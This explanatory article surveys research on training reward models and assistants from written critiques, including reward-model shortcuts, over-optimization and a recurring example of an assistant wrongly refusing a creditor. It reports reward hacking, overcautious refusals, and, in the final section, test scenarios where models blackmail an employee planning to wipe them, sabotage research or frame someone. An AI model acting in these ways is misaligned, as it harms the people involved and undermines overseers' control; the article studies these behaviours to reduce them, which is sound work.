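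The oldest of the five models favoured long answers to school mathematics problems, a known bias of reward models. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, gave lower scores to long answers even when they were correct. The researchers could reduce the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations. This method failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right.

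He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to describe such shortcuts. For one reward model they found six: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back, adding neighbouring topics, sounding decisive, and giving precise-looking confidence figures. For example, changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" polishes the wording without changing the substance.

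To check an explanation, the team had another model add the cited behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher one fell. Even after training on this kind of feedback, the explanations passed both checks only 38% to 48% of the time. Working out afterwards why a reward model gave a score is difficult, so it would be better to control what the model learns in the first place.

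He and colleagues then rewrote rejected answers to include the shortcuts and retrained the reward models to keep rejecting the rewritten answers. On a test of resistance to these shortcuts, two models that had both scored 70.2 rose to 77.8 and 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised them to 74.8 and 76.2. Much of the improvement therefore came from having more data. A third model, which started at 76.9, gained about a point with either kind of data.

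This remedy uses additional cases instead of reasons. In the box example, if a person judges a red box and a blue box of the same size equally good, the reward model has to set $b$ to zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) applies this idea to language models by choosing ties for training according to how they affect reliance on misleading features. One well-chosen case can therefore have the same effect as a reason, much as a ruling with a reason in Horty's logic binds like a ruling on a harder case.

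Somebody has to suspect redness before they would look for a red box and a blue box of equal size. Removing one suspected shortcut may also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized a language model for long answers while training it against a reward model. Its answers got shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward for every answer. The evaluator has to look at what the newly trained model produces and track several features at once.

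A positive reason such as "because it is large" counts against every other explanation of the choice, including ones nobody has thought of, while a negative reason such as "not because it is red" excludes only redness. ReCouPLe's strict penalty uses this advantage, but it also excludes features that deserved some weight.

### From larger cubes to legal papers

All of this assumes that the stated reason is true. In the cube and odd-one-out experiments, programs generated the reasons, so the stated reasons were the real ones. People may leave out what influenced them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with participants' ratings of AI answers, but the survey about their priorities had not asked about it.

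The reasons were also short, and each named something the learner could detect in its input. A learner can easily detect that "the cube is larger", but a small reward model might have no feature that corresponds to privacy. If so, it would attach the words "it respects the other person's privacy" to whichever feature came closest.

Unlike the cube reason, which is true only of the preferred option, the reason in "Help, because the user must serve legal papers" is a fact about the request, so it is equally true whether the assistant helps or refuses. If the part of the representation along the reason captured only the legal papers, it would be identical for both answers and couldn't explain why the reviewer preferred one. She would have to restate her reason as a property of the answer, such as "it helps someone who must serve legal papers". The training data would also need requests from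 people with no papers to serve, where the reviewer prefers the refusal. Otherwise the learner could satisfy the reason by helping everyone.

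## How are language models trained on written critiques?

The reward models in the cube experiments had to learn from scratch which part of a scene matched the words "the cube is larger", whereas a language model has already learned what most words mean. If an assistant refuses to help Mr Hale's creditor and a reviewer writes, "You should have helped, because the user must serve legal papers," a current model will usually give a better answer when it tries again. But the improvement lasts only for that conversation, and the model will refuse the next creditor too unless the developer trains the improvement into it or stores the critique where the model will read it again.

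Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. They order the methods that change the model according to how much each one compresses the critique. The table below adapts their ordering, starting with the methods that keep the least of the critique.

| Method | What the model learns from | Does the reason stay with its case? |
|---|---|---|
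| Score or preference pair | request, answers, verdict | no |
| Imitating the revision | request, revised answer | only if the revised answer states the reason |
| Self-distillation | request, answer, and how the critique changed the model's output | no |
| Feedback-conditional policy | request, original answer, critique | yes |
| Prompt or memory | nothing, since the weights stay fixed | yes, if the text also describes the case |

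### Reducing the critique to a verdict

The simplest method is to train on a critique's verdict and discard its text. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, using about ten principles written in plain English. In the second stage, they gave a model a request, two answers and one of the principles, and the model chose the answer that fit the principle better. In some versions, it reasoned in writing before choosing. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant. The reward model received the request, the answers and the choice, but not the principle or the reasoning.

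In process supervision, annotators judge each step of a solution separately, and the reward model learns one score per step. This keeps slightly more information than a single score for the whole solution, because it shows which step was wrong, though not what was wrong with it. According to Tayal and colleagues, it also works much better.

Other methods, such as C3PO (2024), build a preference pair from an answer the model wrote before the feedback and one it wrote afterwards. For Mr Hale's creditor, the pair would be the refusal and an offer to help. This is an ordinary preference label, which omits the reason given in the feedback. A developer can also train the reward model to write a critique before its score, as Ye and Benton (2026) did in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* when they compared critiques with scores from the same judge. However,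 the assistant still learns only from the score.

### Imitating the revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used critiques to produce better examples for a model to copy. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback, has three steps:

1. A person reads a model's answer and describes its most important fault.
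2. A model writes several revisions with the critique in view, then picks the one that best incorporates it.
3. The developer trains a model to produce the chosen revision from the request alone.

The team tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,000 critiques from paid annotators. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Training directly on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, a difference that may be due to chance. Both methods did worse than using a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons to choose the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. Applying the same selection to the critique-trained model's summaries raised the figure to 50.8%.

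Critiques account for only part of the improvement in the revisions. When the team told the model to improve a summary without giving it a critique, judges preferred the result to the original 59.4% of the time. With a critique, the figure was 63.9%, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Even the selected revisions addressed the critic's main point only 57.4% of the time, so much of what the reviewers asked for never reached the training data. Newer models follow written instructions far better than the GPT-3 models in this experiment, so they should incorporate more of the feedback.

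The first stage of Constitutional AI replaced the human critic with a model. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked to find anything harmful in its answer, the model writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrites the answer as a refusal. Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle with principles drawn at random, then trained a model on the original requests and the final revisions, leaving out the critiques. The critiques still had an effect, because revisions that followed a critique were less harmful than revisions written without one.

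In the wifi example, the revised answer still included the reason, that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy, because the team wanted an assistant that explains its refusals. Helpful answers often contain no such explanation. For Mr Hale's creditor, the revision might read, "Start with his last known address and the county's property records. If that fails, a process server can trace him." Training on the request and this answer preserves the decision to help and a good way of helping, but not the fact that the legal papers justified the decision.

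Applying the same reason to many requests can restore some of what each example loses. Suppose the reviewer's sentence guides the revision of a thousand answers about home addresses, some to litigants and some to people who are just curious. The revised answers will differ according to whether the user has legal papers to serve, and the model can learn the reason from that contrast, though it needs many cases to learn what the reviewer stated once. Learning from such contrasts also explains how a handful of principles could shape an assistant that never received them during training.

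### Training the model to do without the critique

Imitation gives every chosen revision the same weight, regardless of how much the critique improved it. Several methods from 2026 use more of this information. They build on context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a certain text were in its prompt, in this case a critique of the model's own answer. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model with the critique serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

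*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model answers a request, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes the second answer more likely in response to the original request alone. It weights each second answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose one of four first answers to a puzzle is right, and all four second answers are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the first answers average 0.25, so each second answer gets a weight of 0.75. GRPO, the standard algorithm for training on scores, compares answers within a group and favours those above the group's average. It would give all four second answers a weight of zero because their scores are the same, so the model would learn nothing from the most successful critiques.

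The team also trained the model to predict the critique of its first answer, alongside ordinary training on rewards. This variant links each critique to the case it addresses, because the model learns to write the critique after reading the request and the answer.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, scores only | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 6% | 37% | 80% | 88% |
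| Mathematics (MATH500) | 38% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

All these results are for answers the model gave without seeing a critique. Simply rewarding both the first and second answers left the puzzle score at 35%, because the model got better at using critiques but not at answering without them. Replacing the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct also gave worse results. However, the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the model being trained had 8 billion, so some of the gain probably comes from the larger model's knowledge.

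Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, dispensed with the second answer. Their model rereads its first answer with the feedback $f$ in view, and training adjusts each token, a word or piece of a word, according to

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after request $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. In the paper's example, a user asks for code that lists the numbers up to $n$. The model's code sets the limit at $n+1$, which includes $n$, and the user replies, "Don't include n." When the model is given this feedback, the "+ 1" becomes much less likely, while most of the code is unaffected. If its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, $A_t$ would be about $-2.2$, and training would make that token less likely.

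On recent programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt. Averaging the token adjustments into one number per answer still beat GRPO, so the feedback's content and its token-level placement both seem to have helped. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than GRPO. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher relies on its existing ability to interpret the feedback, so a model that misunderstands a reason will train itself on the misunderstanding.

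The form of the critique also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher either a complete correct solution to a mathematics problem or a critique that repeated the student's correct steps and rewrote the faulty one. The critique led to 35.8% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for the solution. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and they reported each method's best result during training. Their more informative analysis of individual tokens found that the complete solution made nearly every token of the student's answer less likely, even when the answer was right, because the solution was worded differently. A critique that called a step correct without repeating it had much the same effect. By the same logic, a reviewer who corrected the refusal by writing her own ideal answer would also train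 the assistant to copy her phrasing.

Critiques can also come from users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) used the user's next message as feedback. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, training made words such as "Hey" less likely. When the user changed the subject, training had almost no effect. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard test of answer quality from 49.3% to 51.9%. But the method can't distinguish an honest correction from manipulation. A stalker who replied, "You should have helped, because I have to serve legal papers," would teach the assistant the same thing as the reviewer.

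Most of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied social behaviour, where quality is partly a matter of opinion. A model trained on both its first and second answers averaged 0.73 across ten tasks, compared with 0.68 for GRPO. In role-played negotiations, GRPO made the model worse at keeping secrets because its single score mixed secrecy with other goals, while the model trained with critiques kept secrets better. Token-by-token self-distillation collapsed on most measures in these negotiations, so its success on programming doesn't show that it would work for norms.

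In every version, the critique determines how the weights change, but the student model never receives the reviewer's reason alongside the request. It might therefore learn to help people with legal papers, or just to refuse less often.

### Training the model to match an answer to a critique

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) keeps the critique in the training data. It trains a model, called a feedback-conditional policy, to produce the kind of answer that would receive a given comment.

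In the offline stage, a model answers many requests and a judge comments on each answer. The developer then puts the comment in front of the request and trains the model to reproduce the answer it gave, whether good or bad. Formally, training maximizes the average of $\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)$, where $o$ is the answer, $x$ the request and $c$ the comment. With enough data, the result approaches

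$$P(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o')},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the judge would make that comment about that answer. This is Bayes' rule. To get good answers from the trained model, the developer puts praise in front of each request.

Suppose the original assistant refuses Mr Hale's creditor 80% of the time, offers to search public records 15% of the time and recommends a process server 5% of the time. The reviewer writes "Good, this helps the user serve legal papers" after 60% of the offers to search, 40% of the recommendations and none of the refusals. With that comment in front of the request, the ideal trained model would offer to search with probability

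$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.6}{0.15 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4} \approx 0.82.$$

It would recommend a process server the other 18% of the time and never refuse.

The reviewer wrote her correction about a refusal, so the model learns to refuse when "You should have helped, because the user must serve legal papers" comes before the request. To get a better answer, the developer must supply the opposite comment, and the model must use its knowledge of language to infer what kind of answer would receive that comment. Luo and colleagues expect models to be able to do this, much as image generators can draw a surfing banana without having been trained on a picture of one.

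This method keeps the whole ruling, because the request, the refusal and the reason appear together in one training example. But the reason may have little influence when somebody uses the assistant. A developer who doesn't know what each user will ask has to put general praise, such as "accurate and clear", in front of every request. Whether the assistant then helps a landlord deliver an eviction notice depends on whether it has learned to associate that praise with attention to legal papers.

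The online stage tries to strengthen that association. The model answers new requests with praise in front of them, the judge writes a fresh comment on each answer, and training pairs the answer with the fresh comment instead of the praise. If the model wrongly expected an answer to earn praise, it now learns which criticism the answer actually earned. Luo and colleagues compared both stages with methods that use scores, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model:

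| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% | 38.6% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% | 38.5% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% | 38.8% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% | 39.0% |

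The full method was about as accurate as the best score-based method, so the comments brought no clear gain here. GPT-5-nano was the judge that supplied both the comments and the scores for GRPO. The full method still relied on scores and filtering in its offline stage. The team kept only requests to which the model had given both right and wrong answers, and used the judge's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

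A second test shows more directly that the comments controlled the model. The offline model solved 68.5% of one set of mathematics problems when praise came before the problem, and 17.1% when harsh criticism did. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%. An ordinary instruction-trained model hardly responded to the comments. The comment therefore predicted the broad change in behaviour. But the comments came from the pool collected for training, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar reason.

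Some reasons also caused trouble during online training. When the praise mentioned brevity, short answers earned more of it, which made the next answers even shorter. The team had to remove comments about length to keep training stable.

In the Luo experiment, training the model to write critiques, instead of answers that match them, lowered its mathematics accuracy to 9.1%. The critiques in that experiment were brief and general. Song and colleagues got good results from training a model to predict critiques, but they also rewarded correct answers.

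### Keeping the critique as text

A developer can also put the lessons from critiques into the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method in which a language model examines attempts at a task, writes down what went wrong and proposes better instructions. Across six tasks, the resulting prompts beat GRPO by 6% on average, and the method used as few as one thirty-fifth as many attempts. Ye and Benton had less success with this kind of prompt optimization. It recovered 25% of the improvement from extensive training on an expert model's scores for planning research experiments, and none of it for writing stories.

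Rewriting a prompt usually turns decided cases into general rules. The reviewer's correction might become "Help users who need an address to serve legal papers", which covers the man looking for his former partner and omits the fact that nobody was hiding in the original case. A memory can store the case as well. Of the systems Tayal and colleagues describe, Reflexion stores written feedback unchanged, while ExpeL compares successes with failures and extracts general lessons. Storing the whole case is the closest of all these methods to how a judge uses precedent. If the assistant kept the creditor's request, the refusal and the correction together, it could reread them when the second man asked and notice that nobody was hiding in the earlier case.

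The assistant still has to find the right entry, which gets harder as the memory grows. Tayal and colleagues also warn that a mistake in one entry can carry over to later tasks. But a developer can search the memory for the ruling that caused the mistake and delete it. Removing a ruling is much harder once a model has been trained on it.

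## Do written critiques teach more than scores from the same judge?

A critique can teach more than a score only because a better judge wrote it, which may explain part of what Song and colleagues found. A fairer comparison uses a critique and a score from the same judge for the same outputs. Ye and Benton have come closest to making this comparison.

### A stand-in for the expert

The experiment starts from the limits on an expert's time. An expert might have time to judge a few thousand outputs, but reinforcement learning needs judgments on far more, so a reward model has to stand in for the expert. This risks over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the outputs falls.

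Language models filled every role. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan and then scored it from 0 to 100. The stand-in started as a copy of the model doing the writing, so it was much weaker than the expert.

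In the most successful version, training went in rounds:

1. The expert critiques and scores outputs from the untrained writer, and the stand-in learns from them.
2. The writer trains against the stand-in's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert critiques and scores a fresh batch of the writer's outputs.
4. The stand-in learns from the new batch, and the writer resumes training.

Ye and Benton measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered. If $E$ is the average score the expert gives the writer's outputs, this share is

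$$\frac{E_{\text{stand-in}} - E_{\text{start}}}{E_{\text{expert}} - E_{\text{start}}},$$

where the subscripts mean after training with the stand-in, before any training, and after training directly on the expert's own scores. Direct training used on the order of 100,000 expert scores. It raised the expert's average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so a stand-in that recovers 80% of the gap for stories has produced a gain of about 31 points.

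| How the stand-in used the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (it only got the expert's grading instructions) | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in its prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| The same few graded examples in every prompt | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
| Graded examples chosen for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, smaller batches | about 80% | 100% |
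| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, larger batches | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques alone, smaller batches | about 80% | – |

For stories, fine-tuning on the expert's full assessments recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer.

The stand-in in the last row of the table learned from the expert's critiques by context distillation, without seeing the expert's scores. It did as well as a stand-in that was also given the scores. A reviewer who explains what is wrong with an answer may therefore not need to score it too.

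Training the stand-in on scores without critiques worked much worse than training it on critiques. The score-only version had an extra output that predicted the expert's score directly. It started with 20,000 scored stories, more than any other version, yet the writer over-optimized against it within 200 steps after every update. The stand-in that learned from critiques alone started with 3,000 stories and went 500 steps between updates, although training became unstable in later rounds.

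### A few critiques were not enough

Rubrics and examples were meant to be the easy way to use critiques, since a developer can put them in the stand-in's prompt without fine-tuning. The expert model wrote the rubrics after comparing its own assessments with the stand-in's. For stories, the first rubric helped, but later rewrites added almost nothing. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the plain grading instructions. Haiku was already a fairly good judge of plans, so it may have had less to gain from a rubric.

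Choosing the examples carefully made no difference either. Ye and Benton gave the stand-in the cases where its own scores varied most, and those where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither set brought it closer to the expert than random cases did.

Fine-tuning on a small number of critiques lowered the stand-in's agreement with the expert on stories, and agreement rose only with more critiques. Ye and Benton recommend starting with a large batch, in the thousands. That is far fewer than 100,000 scores, but it suggests that correcting the refusal to Mr Hale's creditor once is unlikely to be enough.

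The expert also had to keep deciding new cases. When the team retrained the writer from scratch, stand-ins from the second and third rounds could recover the full gap, but a stand-in that had learned only from critiques of the untrained writer's stories could not. Training makes the writer produce new kinds of story, and this stand-in evidently had not learned enough about them from critiques of the old ones.

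### How far the contest was fair

The expert was a model following a fixed prompt, which included a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Human experts are likely to be less consistent and to write shorter critiques. The expert also gave the final marks, so recovering 100% of the gap means scoring as well with this judge as direct training did, which doesn't show that the stories were good. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. They report that the differences between methods were large compared with the variation between runs, but that variation was still considerable.

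None of this tested whether anyone could forecast the results, and one finding is discouraging. Ye and Benton used a standard first-order approximation to calculate how each training step against the stand-in should change the expert's score. The calculation nearly always predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling. One possible reason is that the writer sometimes suddenly began producing incoherent text or very long stories. A stand-in that agrees with the expert now may therefore not agree a few hundred steps later.

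The comparison between critiques and scores is also flawed, because the stand-ins that learned from critiques wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the one that learned from scores gave a number straight away. Writing an assessment first might help regardless of what the training data contained. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reasoned before scoring with small judges that did not. Models trained against the judges that did not reason came to earn high scores from their judge but very low scores from a much larger model used as the standard. Models trained against the reasoning judges peaked higher by that standard and declined less severely afterwards.

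Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit in *GRAM-R²*. Their reward model, which writes reasons before it picks the better of two answers, chose correctly 85.7% of the time on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. A version trained without reasons scored 80.4%. But that version also wrote no reasons before choosing, so the comparison has the same flaw as Ye and Benton's.

A better comparison for the critiques would be a reward model that also reasons in writing but learns only from verdicts. Several studies from 2026 include such a model.

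### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

These studies use generative reward models, language models that read a request and two answers, write an assessment, and name the better answer. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct verdicts. A model can pick the better of two answers half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it wrote for each correct guess.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. One answer exceeds the limit and never mentions the name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the other answer, as did the human expert. But o3 cited the losing answer's length and missing name, whereas o3-mini cited the winner's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", which it would presumably have cited even if the heading had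 been false.

Models often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' assessments with human critiques of the same answers. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for one specialized 7-billion-parameter reward model. Correct results with bad reasoning were rare in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by chance.

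Bad reasons matter most when a developer uses the judge to train another model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three standard tests, using each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. One copy kept improving, while the other collapsed even though its scores from the judge rose throughout. The judge used to train the copy that collapsed had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on one test, compared with 40% for the other judge. This doesn't prove that the reasons were responsible, because there were only two judges and they also differed in size and training.

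### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The controlled experiments below all use HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which human annotators compared two answers and explained their choice in writing, so each verdict and its reasons come from the same people.

Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate points, such as "the answer exceeds 100 characters". Their reward model lists its own reasons before its verdict, and another model matches these one-to-one with the human points. The reward for the reasons is a measure called average precision,

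$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P(k)\, m_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the annotator made three points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. It gets $(1 + 2/3)/3 \approx 0.56$. If the matches had come second and fourth, it would get $(1/2 + 2/4)/3 \approx 0.33$, so the measure favours putting the important reasons first. The final reward multiplies this number by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong.

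The comparison model had the same training except that its reward depended on the verdict alone. Both wrote reasons.

| Reward model | Reward for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The team then used the two larger reward models to train an assistant. On a creative writing test, the assistant scored 69% with the reward model trained on reasons and 62% with the other. On difficult general requests, it scored 21% and 19% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

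Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse than they were before any training. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons nearly eliminated this problem.

The improvement mostly did not carry over to unfamiliar material. On HelpSteer3, the share of human points found by the model rewarded for reasons rose from 25% to 37%. On creative-writing examples explained by a different group of annotators, it rose only from 24% to 25%. The model trained on verdicts fell to 17% on those examples, so rewarding reasons mostly prevented a decline there.

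The reward also has to cover the verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its assessment, because the reward didn't depend on whether the two agreed. Training has to tie a reviewer's explanation to her ruling, much as ReCouPLe had to tie the preference to the stated reason in the cube experiments.

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment but used a different measure of how well the model's critique matched the human one. They report that average accuracy across seven tests rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores they list for the better model average 63.4%, which would make the gain about two points instead of three. An assistant trained with the better reward model won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only version and lost 39%, and it gave shorter answers.

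Their reward for reasons was also easy to exploit. When the reward counted only how many of the points made by humans the model had covered, the model produced many criticisms to match as many points as possible. The team switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points, but late in training the model learned to repeat the same criticism. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models that output only a number still scored higher than this one, although they had different base models and training data.

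Lai and colleagues rewarded the model only when its reasons matched a reference assessment. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, and for most of the data it was given the human verdict and asked to explain it. In five of six comparisons, accuracy differed by less than a point from training on verdicts alone. The reasons improved much more. On HelpSteer3, 29% of the 14-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 47% after training on verdicts alone. Lai and colleagues report that assistants trained with the new reward models improved across science, coding, instruction following and general tasks, so a test that counts only verdicts can miss most of the benefit of training on reasons.

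### A less flattering rerun

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several of these methods on the same base models. It used 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques from HelpSteer3. The others covered areas such as code, mathematics, safety and writing. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
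| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Method of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Method of Wang, Wang and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The two earlier methods did about as well as training on verdicts. That result is more impressive for the first method, which had only a fifth of the data because it can only use comparisons that come with critiques. Li and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than the competing methods. Even so, the large gains in the original papers seem to depend a good deal on the set-up.

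Their own method trains a second model on the human critiques. For each pair, this model writes a checklist of points that a good assessment should cover. The reward model gets extra reward for covering those points correctly. If all its attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict, it retries one of them with the checklist and a note of what that attempt missed, but without the right answer. After training, the reward model works without the checklist.

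When Li and colleagues used the checklists only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, Gemma's average was 67.4%, the same as with verdicts only. Wang, Wang and colleagues had similarly found that rewarding reasons where critiques existed and only verdicts elsewhere did worse than rewarding verdicts everywhere. The critiques helped when their lessons were also applied to the other 48,000 cases.

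The checklist writer had to keep adjusting what it learned from the human critiques, using the verdicts on the new comparisons as a guide. When it learned from the critiques and then stayed fixed, the average fell to 66.7%, slightly below training on verdicts. So the considerations annotators cited in one set of cases were a useful starting point for others but worked poorly as fixed rules, as common-law judges also tend to find.

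### Is it only more text?

The simplest rival explanation is that critiques help by making a model write more before it decides. This could explain part of Ye and Benton's result, but not the advantage that Wang, Liu and colleagues found, since both of their reward models wrote reasons. Length may still have played a role there, because they didn't limit the number of reasons during training, and adding a reason to the end of the list can never lower average precision. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, all methods produced assessments of comparable length, and those from their own method still agreed best with the human critiques.

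The content of the explanations also seems to matter. Wang, Mu and colleagues had various models write explanations for 100,000 comparisons that had only verdicts, then trained the same reward model on each set. It scored 64.7% on RM-Bench with explanations from GPT-4o, and 72.6% with explanations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had first been trained on HelpSteer3's human explanations. The verdicts were identical, and GPT-4o is generally a much stronger model than the Llama model. Part of the difference may come from the style or format of the explanations, because the smaller model had learned to write like the human annotators.

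Li and colleagues came closest to comparing a verdict alone ("Help") with a verdict and its reason ("Help, because the user must serve legal papers"). They kept all 60,000 comparisons and verdicts the same and varied only how many had human critiques attached, from none to 12,000. With more critiques, the trained model's verdicts were more accurate and its assessments were better. But a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the critiques into the checklists used for training, so each added critique also brought in some of that model's knowledge.

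These experiments also can't separate the value of knowing the reason for a verdict from the value of having more information about the case. A control could pair each verdict with a critique of the same length written about a different case, much as Lampinen and colleagues gave some of their simulated agents explanations unrelated to the scene.

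## Does training on reasons change behaviour in unfamiliar situations?

The reward models in the last section judged new answers, but mostly to familiar kinds of request. Two studies from May 2026 tested whether training on reasons also helps in situations unlike anything in a model's training. Both studies trained models largely on conversations and documents, then tested them as agents working alone. In one test, a model handling a company's email finds messages showing that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Researchers call harmful acts of this kind agentic misalignment, and they designed these fictional scenarios to elicit such acts.

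### Ten thousand good examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this behaviour in its own models. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The team had Claude generate similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the harmful option. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every one showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests.

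The team then regenerated the responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The team removed this instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which now discussed ethics and values at greater length. The rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

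Two published samples show what the instruction changed. In the sample without it, a model that assesses damaged fishing boats reads emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. The model spends most of its answer on boat safety and rejects sabotage in one sentence, saying it "would compromise my integrity". In the sample with the instruction, a model that could alter performance data notes that doing so would be deceptive, falsify records and break a compliance rule, then looks for a proper way to object. Since both samples give a reason, the experiment compared brief reasons with fuller ones, not a bare decision ("Help") with a reasoned one ("Help, because the user must serve legal papers"). The instruction also told the model to defer to humans, which changed the values it expressed.

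### Advice for somebody else's dilemma

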